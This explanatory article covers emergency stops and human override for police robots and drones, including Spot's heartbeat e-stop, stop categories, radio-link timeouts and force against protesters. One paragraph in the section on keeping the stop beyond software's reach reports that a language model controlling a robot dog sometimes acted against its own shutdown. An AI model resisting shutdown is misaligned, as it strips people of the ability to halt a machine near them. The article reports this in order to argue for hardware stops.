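# Kill switches and human override for autonomous robots at protests, in emergencies and at borders

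## What a kill switch and a human override are

"Kill switch" is the popular name for any control that halts or disables a machine, such as a red button on its body, a radio remote or a software command. It is one kind of human override, which is any means by which a person replaces, blocks or ends a machine's decision. Police forces, emergency services and border agencies now use robots and drones that move, watch and occasionally apply force with little human input. Engineers have long had agreed rules for stopping a machine in a factory, but the rules for machines that work in a crowd or in the air above a border are less settled.

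On 7 July 2016 a Knightscope K5, a five-foot, 300-pound wheeled patrol robot, collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, and accounts differ on whether it stopped. The boy had a scraped leg and a swollen foot. His mother said that the robot hit his head, that he fell face down and that it kept moving, as Farber reported in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (2016). Knightscope's statement, printed in full in Crowe's *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (2016), said that the robot veered left to avoid the boy, that he ran backwards into it and that it stopped. According to Knightscope, its sensors registered no vibration alert, and it resumed patrolling once the family had picked him up and the path was clear.

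Neither account mentions anyone pressing a button. Reporters recorded human intervention only afterwards, when the shopping centre docked its two robots, according to KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*.

Suppose a guard had been standing there. He could have intervened in any of four ways, depending on what the designers had given him:

- Authorisation: the robot stays where it is until a person says yes. The K5 would have waited beside the boy for permission to move off.
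- Veto: the robot goes ahead unless a person says no in time. The K5 would have signalled that it was about to resume, and then resumed if nobody objected.
- Takeover: a person assumes control and drives the robot himself.
- Stop: a person halts the robot, and does nothing else to it.

Authorisation and veto look alike on a screen, since both put a question to a supervisor. If the supervisor is not paying attention, a robot that needs authorisation waits, while a robot subject to a veto proceeds as if it had consent. Takeover requires the most from a person, who needs a view of the surroundings, a working link and some skill at driving the robot. A stop requires the least but also achieves the least; for example, it will not move a robot off a child's foot.

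Real systems mix these. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* describes a prototype patrol robot that approaches a group of people at a flagged trouble spot without waiting for approval, then shows an officer live video. The officer either confirms the emergency and takes over, or dismisses the alert. The robot resumes its patrol only after the officer clicks "Dismiss".

### The emergency stop in machine-safety standards

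An emergency stop is a control that brings a machine to a safe halt. The main rules for it are in ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with protective functions such as the release of trapped people. ISO also requires a design that lets whoever sees danger press the button without first weighing the effects, which is easy to achieve on a production line but very hard almost anywhere else.

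The International Electrotechnical Commission's companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, a page from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, summarises them. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

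In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path until it stands still, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. Category 1 involves a short delay before the power is cut. On the IRC5, an industrial robot controller, the motors use about a second of power to stop the machine before the controller cuts it, as the manual explains under *Protective stop and emergency stop*. For an emergency stop, engineers may choose category 0 or 1 but not category 2, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor. This is probably because category 2 leaves the motors live, so the machine can move again if something else goes wrong. According to Kollmorgen, which makes motors and drives, a stop command must override a start command, and a category 0 stop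 must have priority.

Under ISO's rules, an emergency stop holds until a person resets it by hand, and no start command has any effect until then. The reset itself must not restart the machine, so restarting takes a second, deliberate command. Some mobile robots work this way. On the cleaning robot in SoftBank Robotics' *How do I stop the machine in an emergency*, the user twists the button until it springs up, then presses a separate start button. Others come close to breaking the rule. The University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop*, instructions for a research robot, warns that an old navigation goal may still be active after the reset, in which case the robot immediately sets off towards it.

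If Knightscope's account is right, the K5's halt was not an emergency stop under these rules, because the robot stopped and restarted by itself. If a guard had pressed an emergency stop built to ISO's rules, the robot would have stayed still until someone decided it should move again.

### Outside the factory fence

ISO allows the emergency stop only as a complement to other safeguards. Factories rely mainly on those other safeguards. A fence or a light barrier keeps people away, and those who do go near have been trained. In *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026), an executive at a robot company told 人民日报 (the People's Daily) that industrial robots used to stay mostly inside specialised sites with trained operators. The executive said that robots now work in shopping centres, exhibition halls and tourist spots, and that some buyers neither follow the safety rules properly nor train their operators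 enough.

The same article describes an accident at a trade fair in Shenzhen in November 2016. A member of staff pressed "forward" instead of "back" and sent a robot into a glass stand, and falling glass cut a visitor's ankle. According to the manufacturer, an open face cover had disabled the robot's obstacle sensors, and the employee then failed to press stop in time. He was right there, but with the sensors off, preventing the collision depended on how fast he reacted. In June 2026 a robot dog struck a two-year-old girl outside a robot shop in Wuhan. Her family says another child was at the controls.

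When a robot operates among strangers, it is also unclear who should have the stop button. If any passer-by can stop a police robot, so can the person it is following, but if only the police can, a parent whose child is under the wheels has to find an officer first. The people who have to deal with a robot on the spot may be neither its owner nor its operator. In Macau, a humanoid robot frightened a 70-year-old woman in the street, and police officers led it away and returned it to the education centre that owned it, according to Mediafax's *Un robot a fost escortat de polițiști*.

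The person with authority over the robot may be kilometres away. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Knightscope K5 robot* describes three arrangements for monitoring a K5. Emergency dispatchers or assigned officers watch its video when the client is a police force, company analysts watch for private clients who cannot do so continuously, and a company operations centre monitors the condition of the robots themselves. Clients can use that centre's interface to order a robot to park itself. This is useful but much less direct than pressing a stop button, because somebody has to be watching the right robot and the order has to reach it. A remote stop therefore needs a rule for what the robot does when the connection is lost. The Hertfordshire robot halts if its wireless stop device disconnects, and other designs halt when they stop receiving a heartbeat, a signal repeated at short intervals.

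### Remote control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy

How much a person can do also depends on how much the machine does by itself. Under remote control, or teleoperation, a person steers it throughout. Under supervised autonomy, a person sets a task, such as going to a particular place, then watches and can override the machine. Under full autonomy, the machine pursues a general goal, such as patrolling a car park, without anyone watching. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, sets out a similar scale and notes that one robot can operate at several levels. An operator may drive it in the morning, supervise its trip across town at noon and leave it to patrol alone at night. The level of autonomy therefore depends on the task, so a rule for "autonomous robots" has to specify which task it covers.

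Two phrases from the debate on weapons have spread to robots in general. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report, says a robot has a human in the loop if it can select targets and use force only on a human command. It has a human on the loop if it can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. In the terms above, the first is authorisation and the second is supervision with a veto or a stop. A third phrase, out of the loop, covers machines that act with no human input. Human Rights Watch also considers a weapon fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but the supervision is too limited to matter. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favours autonomous weapons, likewise wrote that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were merely a rubber stamp. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) expects autonomous weapons to be used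 in law enforcement as well as in war.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that human control and automation are separate dimensions, and that a good design can have a high degree of both. A surgical robot, for example, automates fine movement and gives the surgeon more control. His warning example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. By the same reasoning, a police agency cannot excuse a missing override by pointing to a robot's autonomy, or claim control merely because a person is somewhere in the system.

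Most police robots reported so far are remotely controlled. Isaacs and colleagues note that bomb-disposal robots, a common type, are largely teleoperated. Since 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones from the roof of their headquarters to emergency calls, with operators flying them from a control room. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, according to company data in Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). An operator is usually close to the controls in this kind of work.

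Some robots deployed in 2026 for patrol and traffic work have begun to make small tactical decisions themselves. Traffic-police robots have worked on the streets of Hangzhou, China, since 1 May 2026. They patrol their posts autonomously, tell cyclists to keep behind the stop line and remind pedestrians to cross properly, as LaPresse reported in *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026). The city's police say the robots had prevented more than 230,000 traffic violations by September. If that figure is even roughly right, it comes to about 1,600 a day, far too many for an officer to have approved each warning, so the robots choose whom to warn.

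Dubai Police showed a self-driving patrol vehicle at a 2026 trade event. It uses facial recognition to look for wanted people and flags suspected fights and thefts. It alerts the operations room, and officers decide what to do, according to Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles*. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are exploring driverless patrol cars that would follow preset routes and stream video to the department's crime centre, the trade site Officer.com reported in *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (2026).

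404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* (2026), an investigation with Proof News, found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. One was New York's trial of a K5 in the Times Square subway station, where the robot patrolled with a police officer beside it, as KION noted. More machines now move, watch and warn without a driver, but no robot in these new patrol deployments uses force on its own.

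### When "off" is not safe

Engineers call a design fail-safe if a fault, or the loss of power or signal, leaves the machine in its least dangerous condition. For a slow wheeled robot on level ground, that condition is usually "off". Avular's *Emergency stop controller* says that the buttons on the Origin One, a small wheeled robot, cut all power to the motors, and the two front motors then brake automatically. Avular warns that the sudden halt could tip the robot over if it carries a top-heavy load. On a slope, an unpowered robot without brakes rolls away, so the robot described in ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* keeps torque on its wheels after the stop. This looks closer to category 2 than to the categories meant for emergencies, but it may well be the better choice on a ramp.

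For other machines, cutting the power or stopping can itself be dangerous. A drone with rotors falls when its power is cut, which over a crowd means falling on people. Its safe response has to be a manoeuvre, such as hovering, flying home or landing, and its designers must choose in advance which of these it performs if the radio fails (the lost-link procedure). A walking robot needs power to stay upright, and without it can collapse onto whoever is next to it. A driverless car can usually brake to a stable, stopped state, called its minimal risk condition, but it may stop in the path of a fire engine. A robot dragging a casualty out of a burning building would leave that person in danger if it stopped halfway.

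ISO's standard covers some of this. It requires a stop that creates no additional hazards, allows a machine to keep a magnetic clamp energised so that it does not drop its workpiece, and exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. But these provisions depend on the designer knowing beforehand what the machine will be doing and who will be near it, and nobody knows that for a machine flying over a protest. The person with the control then has to consider the effects before pressing it, which the factory button was supposed to make unnecessary.

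So the presence of a kill switch settles little by itself. Four questions get at what it is worth:

- Who can intervene? It may be a bystander, the officer on the spot, a supervisor in a control room or only the manufacturer.
- By what means? A button on the machine needs someone within reach, and a remote command needs a working link. Either may turn out to be a veto where the public imagines an authorisation.
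- How fast? A K5 typically travels at about one mile an hour, or roughly half a metre a second, and Knightscope put the whole Palo Alto incident at a few seconds. A remote supervisor would have had to notice the boy, understand what was happening and act within that time.
- What does the machine do next? It may stay put, fall, fly home or block a road, and it may start again before anyone has agreed that it should.

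## How a legged patrol robot is stopped

The Massachusetts State Police bomb squad was an early police user of Spot, which it leased from Boston Dynamics for a three-month trial. The force used it to scout dangerous places and not to harm anyone, a company vice-president said in Inverse's *Boston Dynamics says robot dogs aren't meant to harm*. Spot is a useful example because Boston Dynamics publishes the robot's developer documentation, so anyone can trace a stop from a supervisor's screen to the motors.

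Spot weighs 32.7 kg with its battery, is 1.1 metres long and walks at up to 1.6 metres a second, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023). The company intends it for industrial sites and places with restricted or controlled access. Under the *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), it is not for use near children or others who may not understand its hazards, unless the documentation allows it. Conditions on a pavement beside a demonstration are very different. Under the manual, the customer, here the police, is responsible for assessing the risks of each use.

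### From the supervisor's screen to the motors

Spot's software stop works by heartbeat: the motors keep their power only while a supervisor's device keeps sending one. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* calls the program that sends it an endpoint. Setting one up takes four steps:

1. Configuration: a program tells the robot exactly how many endpoints to expect and how long each may stay silent (the timeout).
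2. Registration: each endpoint claims one of those places. In the code that Boston Dynamics (2023) supplies to developers, a newly registered endpoint immediately demands a stop, so somebody has to release the robot on purpose.
3. Check-in: the endpoint sends its heartbeat. With every reply the robot issues a new number, and the next heartbeat must carry the right response to it. After a wrong response the clock keeps running, so a stuck program that repeats an old message cannot keep the robot walking.
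4. Power: once every endpoint has checked in on time without demanding a stop, the robot allows its motors to switch on. Somebody still has to send a separate command to switch them on.

The last step matches ISO's rule on resets.

Each heartbeat also carries one of three stop levels. NONE allows the robot to operate. CUT removes power from the motors at once, like a category 0 stop. SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot halt and sit down before cutting motor power, which is close to a category 1 stop.

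In Boston Dynamics' *Creating an E-Stop endpoint*, a sample program for developers, the red STOP button sends CUT and a green button releases the robot. The company's *Robot Services* encourages developers to sit the robot down first where possible, because an abrupt cut makes it drop. Both choices are defensible, since someone who hits a red button in a panic probably needs the robot to stop immediately. But a police department that adopted the sample unchanged would give its officers only the abrupt stop.

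Boston Dynamics' *Protocol Documentation* defines two deadlines that apply if the heartbeat stops. At the first, the robot tries to reach a safe state, usually by sitting, and then disables its motors. At the second, it cuts the power whatever position it is in. The second typically comes three to four seconds after the first, unless the customer chooses otherwise.

Whether Spot stops after losing contact depends on its settings. For the one endpoint that older software required, Boston Dynamics permits a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or more than 18 hours, which is too long to give any protection. Since software release 3.3, Spot can also operate with no endpoint. Developers can instead choose to program a graded response to lost contact, using the service described in Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*. In the company's example, the robot records the event after 10 seconds without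 contact, starts an automatic return after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60.

The 2023 manual gives tighter figures for loss of contact with the controller. Spot sits after three seconds and turns its motors off after eight. A department telling a city council how its robot stops would therefore have to state the timeout and what the robot does when it expires, not just that the robot has a heartbeat.

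### The driver and the person with the stop

Spot's designers separated the right to drive the robot from the right to stop it. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, driving requires a lease, a digital token that only one program can own at a time, and the robot rejects movement commands from any other program. The heartbeat message has no field for a lease, so an endpoint can halt the robot without holding the lease. One officer can drive the robot with a tablet while another, with a clear view of the people nearby, can stop it from a different device.

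When the driver's tablet and the second officer's device send different stop levels, the robot follows the stricter one. If the second officer sends CUT, the driver cannot cancel it from the tablet. Neither of them can deregister their device as a stop endpoint while the motors are on.

Taking control of the robot follows different rules from stopping it. A program can seize the lease, which grants control of the robot, but Boston Dynamics advises that only a human who knows what they are taking control from should do this. A supervisor who seized the lease while the robot was halfway up a staircase would have to guide it the rest of the way.

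Splitting the roles roughly doubles the chances of a dropout that stops the robot, because every endpoint must keep checking in and either officer's device can fail to do so. The second officer also has to know that the stop still works. If someone reconfigures the robot and the new configuration no longer includes a device, the developer code makes that device report an error and disable itself, to show that it can no longer stop the robot. This is good design, but the officer has to look at the screen to see the error.

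Ordinarily, one officer both drives the robot and holds the stop, relying on the same view and radio link for both. When an operator uses the Boston Dynamics tablet, the configuration needs only one emergency-stop endpoint, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*, documentation from a company that makes software for robots and drones.

### Stops on the robot itself

Spot also has a motor lockout button that works without radio. According to Boston Dynamics' *SPOT User Manual*, it mechanically disconnects the motors from their power, and a person has to press it by hand. It is normally used to make the robot safe to handle and lift, and is awkward for stopping a moving robot. DroneDeploy says the button is at the rear of the body, so somebody would have to catch up with the robot and reach down to press it. That would mean going against the advice in Emesent's *Limitations & Safety*, guidance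 for a mapping device that Spot can carry, to stay two metres away while the motors are active.

A customer who wants a fast stop of known reliability has to add one. Spot's payload ports, the sockets for attachments, include a safety input that works as a closed electrical loop. When a button opens the loop, the robot cuts power to the motors within 200 milliseconds. Boston Dynamics puts the rate of dangerous failures at 1.1 per million hours. The customer can wire in any emergency stop device that complies with ISO 13850. If the customer caps the port instead, the input does nothing.

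The "E-Stop" in the developer documentation is not an emergency stop in ISO's sense, which is an optional extra on Spot. The manual requires the operator to have full visibility of the robot and its surroundings, and to use the stop only when there is no other way to resolve an immediate emergency, because stopping may make the robot fall. The operator therefore has to weigh the risks before pressing it, which ISO's rules were meant to avoid.

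### Why a power cut makes a walking robot fall

Without power, Spot's legs give way because its motors have to hold the leg joints. Spot also needs its motors to keep its balance when it walks. In its normal gait, it moves on alternating diagonal pairs of legs, so for much of the time it is balancing on little more than a line between two feet, and it stays up by getting the next pair down in time. It also has a slower crawl that keeps three feet on the ground, so its weight can rest inside the triangle between them, but the motors still have to hold the joints.

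When stopped on flat ground, the robot sinks from a walking height of 61 cm to roughly its sitting height of 19 cm. Boston Dynamics gives a maximum stopping distance of one metre. On a slope or staircase, the robot may tip over.

A robot with an arm can fall across a wider area than one without. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) covers the 40.5 kg version of Spot, which has an arm with a gripper. When the power is cut, the arm collapses along with the legs. The designers preferred this to locking the joints, because a stiff arm could flail or prevent the robot from settling. The operator cannot predict where the legs and arm will end up, and should allow 1.2 metres in front and behind and two metres at the sides. A dense crowd leaves no such clearance, so cutting the power there could make the robot fall against people's legs.

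Stairs complicate even the gentle stop. If Spot loses contact with its controller on a staircase, it first tries to walk off the stairs, up or down, overriding other movement commands. This is probably the right choice, but operators need to know that the robot may respond to a stop by walking. The wired stop takes effect even if the robot is still on the stairs. Boston Dynamics warns people not to stand on a staircase where Spot is active, below the staircase's open rails or within two metres of the bottom.

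A humanoid has further to fall and only two feet to stand on. If one 1.7 metres tall toppled about its feet like a uniform rod, its head would hit the ground at a speed of √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and L is the height. That is about 7 metres a second, or 25 km/h, and the robot could land on anyone within 1.7 metres. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and land more slowly, but it could still land on someone.

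ISO is developing safety requirements, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that would fall over without constant correction, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. The standard was still a working draft in 2025. It is meant for industrial robots, so it would not cover a police robot on a public street unless buyers or regulators chose to apply it there.

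Defining the safe state is the hard part of any such standard. For Spot on level ground, the safe state is sitting with the motors off. For a humanoid among people, standing still or kneeling under power may be safer than collapsing, but stopping with the power on is a category 2 stop, which the existing rules do not accept for emergencies.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

The distance a machine covers between the first sign of danger and standstill is:

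d = v(t_notice + t_decide + t_link + t_machine) + v²/2a

Here v is the machine's speed before braking and a is its deceleration while braking. The four times are how long the person takes to notice the danger, how long they take to decide to act, how long the signal takes to arrive and how long the machine takes to react. The machine covers the first part of the distance at speed v and the second part while braking.

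The table shows the formula applied to a walking robot and a drone. All the input values are illustrative, and none was measured in a police operation.

| | Walking robot (illustrative) | Drone (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, v | 1.6 m/s | 12 m/s |
| Time to notice | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Time to decide | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Link delay | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Machine's reaction | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Deceleration, a | 1.9 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
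| Distance at full speed | 4.0 m | 30 m |
| Braking distance | 0.7 m | 18 m |
| Total, d | 4.7 m | 48 m |

The walking robot's speed matches Spot's top speed, and its reaction time matches the maximum response time of Spot's wired stop. Its deceleration is what Spot would need to stop from top speed within the maker's one metre, including the distance travelled during the reaction time.

The supervisor's delay accounts for 3.2 of the 4.7 metres the walking robot travels before it stops. Removing the link and machine delays would save only 0.8 metres. Slowing the robot to Spot's default setting of 0.9 m/s cuts the total to about 2.5 metres, so a speed limit near people reduces the stopping distance more than a better button would. These figures also optimistically assume that the supervisor takes one second to notice the problem. If it takes five, the robot travels about 11 metres at top speed.

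Braking matters more for the drone because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Halving the speed from 12 m/s to 6 m/s cuts the total stopping distance from 48 metres to 19.5. These figures assume that the drone brakes to a hover. If the operator instead cuts its power at 12 m/s and a height of 30 metres (also an illustrative figure), it falls for about 2.5 seconds and, ignoring air resistance, lands about 30 metres further on.

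### The radio link

The formula applies only if the stop signal arrives. If the link has failed, the robot carries on until its timeout expires, so a short timeout seems better. *Handle disconnections safely*, by Formant, which sells remote-operation software, calls for detecting a lost connection within milliseconds in critical work. A robot that kept walking at Spot's top speed through a three-second timeout would cover 4.8 metres with nobody in control. Boston Dynamics reduces this risk by encouraging developers to repeatedly send short-lived commands, so that the robot stops if the controlling program fails.

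A short timeout can cause needless stops because radios often drop messages. By default, the developer code sends a heartbeat every third of the timeout, so one lost message does not stop the robot. For example, if a device sends one heartbeat a second and the radio loses one in ten at random, a robot that stops after two missed heartbeats in a row would make about 32 needless stops an hour. A robot that waits for five would make one about every 31 hours, but after a real failure it may walk for three seconds longer, covering another 4.8 metres at top speed.

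Real losses tend to come in clusters, when the robot goes behind a wall or the airwaves get busy. The 2023 manual lists ordinary Wi-Fi at 2.4 and 5 GHz, bands that Spot would share with the phones of everyone at a protest. A longer timeout therefore improves reliability less than the calculation suggests. Each needless stop may also leave a robot sitting where people can trip over it, and a team that has seen enough of these stops will be tempted to lengthen the timeout.

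Jamming, which is deliberate radio interference, is hard for the robot to distinguish from a bad connection. It may block a stop command, but a robot that relies on a heartbeat stops when the signal is interrupted. This is the best argument for using heartbeats where someone might interfere. However, it also means that anyone able to disrupt the link can halt the robot, which can be dangerous if it is on a staircase or in the air. No choice of timeout removes this problem, but a safe lost-link procedure reduces the damage, as does a stop on the robot itself that needs no radio.

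Weak authentication is a separate danger because it can let the wrong person command the robot over a working connection. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024), no one can power on the robot, drive it or otherwise take control without an account that the customer controls. The number in each heartbeat shows only that a live program is answering, so whether the right officer is holding the device depends on how the department manages its accounts. A password shared by a whole shift makes both driving and stopping the robot less secure.

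A robot should arguably require less proof of identity for a stop command than for a start command, because a false stop usually does less harm than a false start, though this may not be true on a staircase. Whether bystanders should also be allowed to stop the robot is a separate question.

### Keeping the stop out of the software's reach

A stop that runs on the same computer as the steering can fail along with it. Boston Dynamics partly separates the two on its Spot robot. Firmware (low-level code close to the hardware) verifies the communications of one designated endpoint, and the motor lockout is mechanical.

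Makers of industrial robots have to go further, because safety regulations require that an emergency stop be able to cut the robot's power "without software intervention", according to the *i4H Robots with EtherCAT User's Manual*. The industrial robots it covers have an emergency-stop timer circuit. The installer sets the circuit's delay, then checks that it cuts the power without the software's help.

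The rule dates from a time when the worry was a crash or a programming error. In 2026 researchers reported that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted against its own shutdown. Regardless of why it did so, designers should give whatever steers the robot no means of delaying, blocking or resetting the circuit that stops it, and only a person should be able to reset that circuit.

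For a legged robot, this rule conflicts with the advice to sit the robot down first, because sitting requires working software and powered motors, and an independent circuit can only cut the power. A timer circuit like the i4H's offers a compromise. Pressing the button would tell the software to sit the robot down and would also start a hardware timer. When the timer ran out, the circuit would cut the power whether or not the robot had sat.

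If the timer allowed four seconds, which is about how long Spot needs to settle, a robot whose software did not act on the request could travel another 6.4 metres at top speed. That delay may be acceptable on an empty staircase, where a fall is the main danger. It is far too long if the robot is already pushing into someone, so the person with the stop also needs a way to cut the power at once, even though the robot will fall.

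## Drones and robots at protests, and the argument for a mandatory override

Spot's stop function controls the robot's movement, but several machines that police have used on crowds can also hurt people with what they drop or fire. For those machines, the important questions are who decides to drop or fire something and whether anyone can still intervene afterwards.

### Tear gas from drones in Gaza and India

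On 30 March 2018, Israel's Border Police flew drones over Palestinians marching near the Gaza fence and dropped tear-gas canisters on them. An estimated 30,000 people demonstrated that day. A police spokesman called it one of the first operational uses of the technology, according to CTech's *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters* (2018). Israel appears to have bought hundreds of commercial drones in 2017. The investigative site Bellingcat reported in *First ISIS, then Iraq, now Israel* (2018) that Israeli forces also used such drones to watch the crowds and disable burning kites.

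A commercial drone's electronics keep it steady in the air, but people flew these drones and decided where to release the gas, so there was a human in the loop. The operators chose areas rather than individuals. A police spokesman, Micky Rosenfeld, said that the drones dropped gas in "areas that we want to prevent protesters from reaching", DroneDJ reported. Anyone in such an area breathed the gas. According to INCLO, an international network of civil-liberties groups, and Physicians for Human Rights, the drones gassed violent protesters and peaceful ones alike, including children and older people. They cite a foreign correspondent who saw a drone drop gas about 500 metres beyond the border, above a tent of women and children who were not protesting. Middle East Eye's *Drones over Gaza* (2018) reported injuries, panic and death from gas grenades dropped this way. In 2022 Israeli police began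 using the drones inside Israel as well.

In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi. Here too, officers piloted the drones and chose when to release the gas. Some farmers flew kites to tangle the rotors. Officials in neighbouring Punjab objected that the drones had crossed into their territory, but could only complain to their counterparts in Haryana.

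### A remote launcher in Hebron and a Predator over Minneapolis

In 2022 the Israeli army installed a remotely operated launcher at a checkpoint in Hebron, in the West Bank. The manufacturer, Smart Shooter, designed it to fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The company says that a soldier selects the target and the ammunition, and that the software tracks the target. If so, the soldier authorises the shot, and that judgement depends on what the camera shows. However, a video caption in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robocop can boost police patrol resources 10 fold survey finds* calls a weapon of this kind an "AI-powered gun" for riot control, which suggests that it picks its own targets.

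In May 2020, US Customs and Border Protection flew an unarmed Predator drone over Minneapolis during the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd. The agency normally uses the Predator, a large surveillance aircraft, along the border. The autopilot could hold a course, but a remote crew controlled the flight and officials decided where to send it. The agency said that the drone left after the federal partner that had requested it no longer needed it. The useful override here was an order to leave, since shutting down a large aircraft over a city would be dangerous. Even that order would not erase video that the drone had already transmitted.

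### What lies behind the report of Chinese robot riot squads

A team led by Du Bo at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary police force, described a scenario for using squads of AI-controlled drones against riots in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation*. The South China Morning Post reported on the study in April 2026, and both il Giornale's *Zero contatto fisico* and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *중국에서 드론·로봇개 활용한 ‘무인 시위진압’ 시나리오 공개* (2026) draw on that report. TechRadar's *Robots are fighting wars and helping to quash riots* also describes the scenario as one on paper, although its headline states that China is arming riot police with the drones.

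In the scenario, rumours of a coup bring a crowd into the central square of a large city, where people set out to attack government buildings. The response has four parts:

- Reconnaissance: drones scan the crowd and identify supposed ringleaders.
- Blockade: unmanned vehicles form moving barriers around the crowd.
- "Cognitive warfare": other machines broadcast messages and jam communications.
- Arrest: drones, armoured vehicles and robot dogs seize the ringleaders with nets and tasers.

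An AI system coordinates all of this with no officers on the ground, and the rest of the crowd is supposed to disperse on its own.

The accounts disagree about how much humans would decide. TechRadar says that a human would still decide on arrests from a distance, so each arrest would need authorisation. According to il Giornale, remote supervisors would set the machines' ethical limits but give no tactical orders, leaving the machines to choose on the spot whom to block, follow or seize. It is unclear from these second-hand accounts which is right. Either way, the study is evidence of what some police engineers are thinking about, but it does not show that China has such a squad.

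The machines that Chinese police are known to use or test are more modest. The traffic robots in CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty minus the arrest powers* (2026) look for cyclists without helmets and vehicles stopped over marked lines. NORINCO, a state arms company, is testing a humanoid called Fuxi for patrols and riot control. Fuxi appeared at a Beijing trade show in August 2026 with a shield and a baton, and it can detect suspicious people and push others back with the shield, according to Minfin's *Китай испытывает гуманоидных роботов для патрулирования и противодействия массовым беспорядкам* (2026), which cites the news agency Kyodo. Nothing shown in public suggests that Fuxi decides to use force. It copies the movements of a distant operator, and NORINCO describes it as under human control, according to Newsbomb's *Ρομπότ εκπαιδεύονται για να καταστέλλουν τις ταραχές με γκλομπ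 και ασπίδες*. It weighs about 90 kg, so it could seriously injure someone if it fell in a crowd.

*How to catch a baddie*, a Straits Times report from a police-technology fair in September 2026, describes a robot dog that fires a net at a person who raises a knife and that its Chinese maker, Nexwise, has trained to respond on its own to more than 200 situations. Nexwise says it has sold its robot dogs to 30 Chinese cities and that police used them at the National Games in 2025. These are the vendor's claims, and it is unclear whether any of those cities let the robot fire without approval. If one does, the robot chooses whom to use force on, and a nearby officer can at most stop it.

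### From UN rules on force to a mandatory override

Police already work under international rules on force. The case for making an override mandatory applies those rules to machines:

1. Force must be necessary and proportionate for each person it affects. The UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990) require police to try non-violent means first and to keep any force in proportion to the offence and the legitimate aim. In General Comment 37 (2020), its interpretation of the right of peaceful assembly, the UN Human Rights Committee adds that police should not attribute the violence of some participants to others.
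2. The facts that justify force can change within seconds. A man puts down a stone, or a child runs into the space where the gas is about to land. In 2024 the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly published a model protocol for policing protests that stresses de-escalation, which works only if police can hold back when a crowd calms down.
3. Some harm cannot be undone. The UN human rights office's guidance on less-lethal weapons (2020) uses that name because weapons such as tear gas and stun devices can still kill.
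4. Someone must answer for the result. General Comment 37 makes those who use force accountable for each use of it.

Wherever a machine can use force on a crowd, the law must require that a person be able to prevent or stop that force.

These premises do not show that the override must be human. If force has to fit each person and keep up with events, something must check the machine's decisions, but a second program could do that. The argument also needs the claim that software cannot make these judgements well enough, which is easy to defend at present. Il Giornale lists telling a violent instigator from a panicking bystander in a dense crowd among the unsolved problems in the Chinese scenario, and Kyunghyang Shinmun cites an expert in Beijing who warned that misidentification could hurt innocent civilians.

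When a recognition system is used to find a few violent people in a large crowd, even a low error rate can mean that most of the people it flags are peaceful. Suppose that 30 people in a crowd of 30,000 are violent, and that the system flags 90 per cent of them but also, by mistake, 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 27 violent people and about 300 peaceful ones, so about eleven in twelve of the people it flags have done nothing. These figures are illustrative, and a better system would make fewer mistakes.

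If software did become better than police officers at this, the argument for a mandatory override would have to rest on accountability and on a moral objection to leaving such decisions to a machine. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a legal study for the Geneva Academy, reports two concerns raised by Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial killings. Heyns thought it hard to translate the law's value judgements into algorithms, and he warned that a decision to kill might violate human dignity if no person had weighed it. Better software might resolve the first concern but would not resolve the second.

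Accountability supports a mandatory override only if the supervisor has a real chance to overrule the robot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that wants a complete ban on armed police robots, asks whether the programmer or the police department would be responsible when an autonomous one wrongly hurts someone. Requiring an override means a supervisor can be blamed instead. But a supervisor who had two seconds to veto a decision, based on a blurred picture, had little control over it. The override then makes it easier for the department and the manufacturer to avoid responsibility.

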